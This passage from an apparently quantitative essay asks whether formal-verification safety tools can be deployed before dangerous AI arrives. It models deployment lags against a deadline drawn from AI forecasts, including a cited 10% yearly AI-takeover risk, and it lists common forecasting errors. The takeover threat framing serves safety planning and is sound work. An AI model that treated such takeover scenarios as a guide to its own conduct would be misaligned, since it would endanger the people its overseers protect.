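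Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) predicted when AI would beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work while costing at most five times as much as a person. Their median date was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts. The panel answered before this autumn's results in mathematics and METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its superforecasters' answers also deserve somewhat less weight, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most.

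If organisations adapt as slowly as Kapoor and colleagues expect, that will delay the defence too. A power company has to change its network before verified software can protect it, while an attacker needs only access to a capable model.

### The calculation

Let D be the average number of years until the deadline. The simplest assumption is that the deadline has the same chance of arriving in each coming year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The waiting time then follows an exponential distribution, and a tool that takes exactly L years is in time with probability

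exp(−L/D)

With D = 5, the deadline has about an 18% chance of arriving each year and about a 50% chance of arriving within three and a half years. If the tools take 12 years to pay off, as the academic lag suggests, the chance that they do so before the deadline is exp(−12/5), or 9%.

Real lags vary, so a second version treats the lag as exponential too, with mean L. The tool and the deadline are then in a race, with the tool arriving at a rate of 1/L a year and the deadline at 1/D. The chance that the tool comes first is its share of the combined rate, which simplifies to

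D/(D + L)

| Class | Lag to first deployment | In time, fixed lag | In time, exponential lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic diffusion | 12 years | 9% | 29% |
| Academic diffusion with AI-written proofs | 6.6 years | 27% | 43% |
| Mission programme | 5 years | 37% | 50% |
| In-house team | 3 years | 55% | 63% |
| Mixture without the AI speed-up | | 38% | 51% |

The mixture gives academic diffusion a weight of 0.2 and the other two classes 0.4 each, roughly in proportion to their similarity scores for AI infrastructure (4, 11 and 8). Using the exact proportions also gives 38% with fixed lags, so small disagreements about the scores hardly affect the answer.

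Exponential lags raise every figure because they allow some projects to finish very early. That is hard to believe for academic diffusion. An exponential lag with a mean of 12 years implies an 8% chance of deployment within the first year, but CompCert and seL4 both took at least 10 years. Treating lags of 10, 13 and 14 years as equally likely gives 9%, the same as with a fixed lag, so the fixed-lag figure is the better one. In-house lags vary more relative to their average, so the right figure for them may lie between the two columns.

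The row with AI-written proofs assumes that proofs take up half of the 12 years and that AI does them ten times faster. If proofs take up only a quarter of the 12 years, as with CompCert, the lag is 9.3 years and the chance is 16%.

Every figure in the table also assumes that the project eventually succeeds. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the success rate, but if only half of such projects ever reached deployment, the 38% figure would fall to 19%.

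### What drives the result

Any forecast of the form "probability p within t years" can be turned into a value of D:

D = −t / ln(1 − p)

Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year gives a D of about 2.5 years. That chance is a better guide to the deadline than the 10% takeover risk, since a safety tool must be ready when dangerous systems first exist, whether or not they go on to take over. Lifland and colleagues give a D of 2.6 years at the cautious end of their range and 1.1 years at the other. A median date of 2050 gives a D of about 35 years. The table uses fixed lags and the same weights as before.

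| View of the deadline | D in years | Academic | Mission | In-house | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 65% before 2028 | 1.1 | Under 1% | 1% | 7% | 3% |
| Christiano, one in three within a year | 2.5 | 1% | 14% | 30% | 18% |
| Base case | 5 | 9% | 37% | 55% | 38% |
| Twice the base case | 10 | 30% | 61% | 74% | 60% |
| LEAP panel, median 2050 | 35 | 71% | 87% | 92% | 86% |

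The mixture ranges from 3% to 86%, which is much wider than the spread between classes in any single row. Disagreements about the value of provable safety may therefore be mostly about AI timelines. The choice of class matters most when D is around 6 or 7 years, where the in-house and academic figures are 47 percentage points apart. It matters less at 1.1 years, because almost everything is too late, and at 35 years, because even a slow method will probably arrive in time.

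The fixed-lag result depends on the lag L and the deadline D only through the ratio L/D. Fast AI progress shortens both, and if it halved both, the chance would stay the same. But L will probably shrink less than D, because AI speeds up proofs far more than purchasing or integration. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 can reasonably shorten the lags in the table, but by a smaller proportion than the deadline.

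The choice of application can shorten the lag as well. ARIA gives faster feedback as one of Dalrymple's reasons for turning to information technology.

Delaying the deadline would help too. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks the security work would take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12. If the pause moved the deadline back by a year while verification continued, it would multiply the chance of meeting the deadline by exp(1/D) for any lag longer than a year. With a D of 2.5 years, the chance under the mixture would rise from 18% to 26%.

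The constant yearly risk is the weakest assumption in the calculation. A 10% risk each year adds up to only 27% over three years, well below the 50% that Christiano gives if companies do nothing. The two estimates have different conditions, but together they suggest that the risk rises with time. An exponential distribution also leaves some chance of a very late deadline, however small D is. With a D of 2 years, a tool that takes 3 years has a 22% chance of being ready in time, while someone certain that the deadline is exactly two years away should give it no chance.

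### Errors and which way they push

The following mistakes are easy to make and can change the answer a lot. The figures use fixed lags and a D of 5 years.

| Error | Example | Correct figure | Mistaken figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing payoff levels | Treating the HACMS drone's 16 months as a lag to deployment | 37% | 77% |
| Choosing the class that suits one's conclusion | Using only in-house teams, or only academic diffusion | 38% | 55% or 9% |
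| Counting AI's speed-up twice | Shortening the 6.6-year lag again, to 3.6 years | 27% | 48% |
| Ignoring time already elapsed | Giving a 5-year project that is 2 years old another 5 years | 55% | 37% |
| Ignoring the wait before a start | Assuming that a company has begun when it will need 2 years to decide | 37% | 55% |
| Treating projects as independent | Multiplying the three classes' chances of failure | 55% | 74% |

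Mixing payoff levels usually makes the forecast too optimistic, because demonstrations are what people publicise. It can also make the forecast too pessimistic. A critic who compares ARIA's first verified component with the decades formal methods have taken to spread through industry is applying the timeline for wide adoption to a demonstration.

It can be hard to spot when a forecaster has chosen a class to get a preferred answer, since this may take moving only one case. CompCert and seL4 alone give academic diffusion about an 8% chance of being in time. Adding Astrée, which had a 3-year lag, raises the average to 24%. Either choice is defensible, so a forecaster should decide which cases to include, and set the weights, before calculating any probabilities.

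Double counting will probably become more common as new cases appear. If a company verifies its servers in 2028 with the help of AI, its lag will already include the speed-up, and applying the formula would shorten it a second time. The formula could also shorten historical mission lags too much. HACMS started with the finished proof of seL4, so faster proof writing would have saved it less time than it would have saved seL4's developers.

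Elapsed time counts only if the project still has the same goal, so the 2024 launch of ARIA's programme gives no head start to a firewall team that began in September 2026. With exponential lags, a project that has run for two years is no closer to finishing than a new one. That is another reason to distrust exponential lags for projects that build steadily on earlier work.

The last error in the table comes from forgetting that all projects face the same deadline. If the three lags are exactly 12, 5 and 3 years, the slower projects can't succeed when the fastest one fails, so the chance that at least one finishes in time is the in-house figure, 55%. Extra projects help if their lags are uncertain or if some may fail for technical reasons.

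### When to average classes and when to drop one

Averaging makes sense when a forecaster doesn't know which kind of project will produce the tool. The weights are the probabilities that the tool will come from academic work, a mission programme or in-house work. The forecaster should average the chances of being in time, not the lags. Using the weighted average lag of 5.6 years would give 33% instead of 38%, because a single lag leaves out the possibility of a fast project.

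Averaging the classes makes no sense once the facts about a project are known. If a university group has no customer and no delivery date, its chance is the academic 9%, regardless of how well HACMS did. If an AI developer has set up a verification team with the power to block a release, academic diffusion no longer applies and in-house lags are the natural comparison. For cases in between, dropping only the academic class and weighting the other two equally gives 46%.

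A forecaster should decide whether to keep a class by checking whether the cause of its delays still exists, not by how inconvenient its lags are or how old its cases are. AI has removed much of the proof work but much less of the integration work, so the forecaster should shorten the academic class's lag and perhaps lower its weight, but still give it some weight when nobody has committed to using the result.

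General AI systems have no specification for their behaviour, so neither mission programmes nor in-house teams can serve as precedents, which leaves academic diffusion. Redwine and Riddle's average gave a date of 2041, about 14 years away. The chance of being in time is then 6% with a D of 5 years, and less than 1% with Christiano's 2.5 years. If AI speeds up the other work too, the date moves to about 2032, and the chance with a D of 5 years rises to a little over a third.

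Even these figures are too optimistic for a full guarantee, because they assume that someone can write an acceptable specification and world model. A forecaster still has to estimate the chance of that from the technical arguments, multiply the figures by it, and say that the estimate is a guess.
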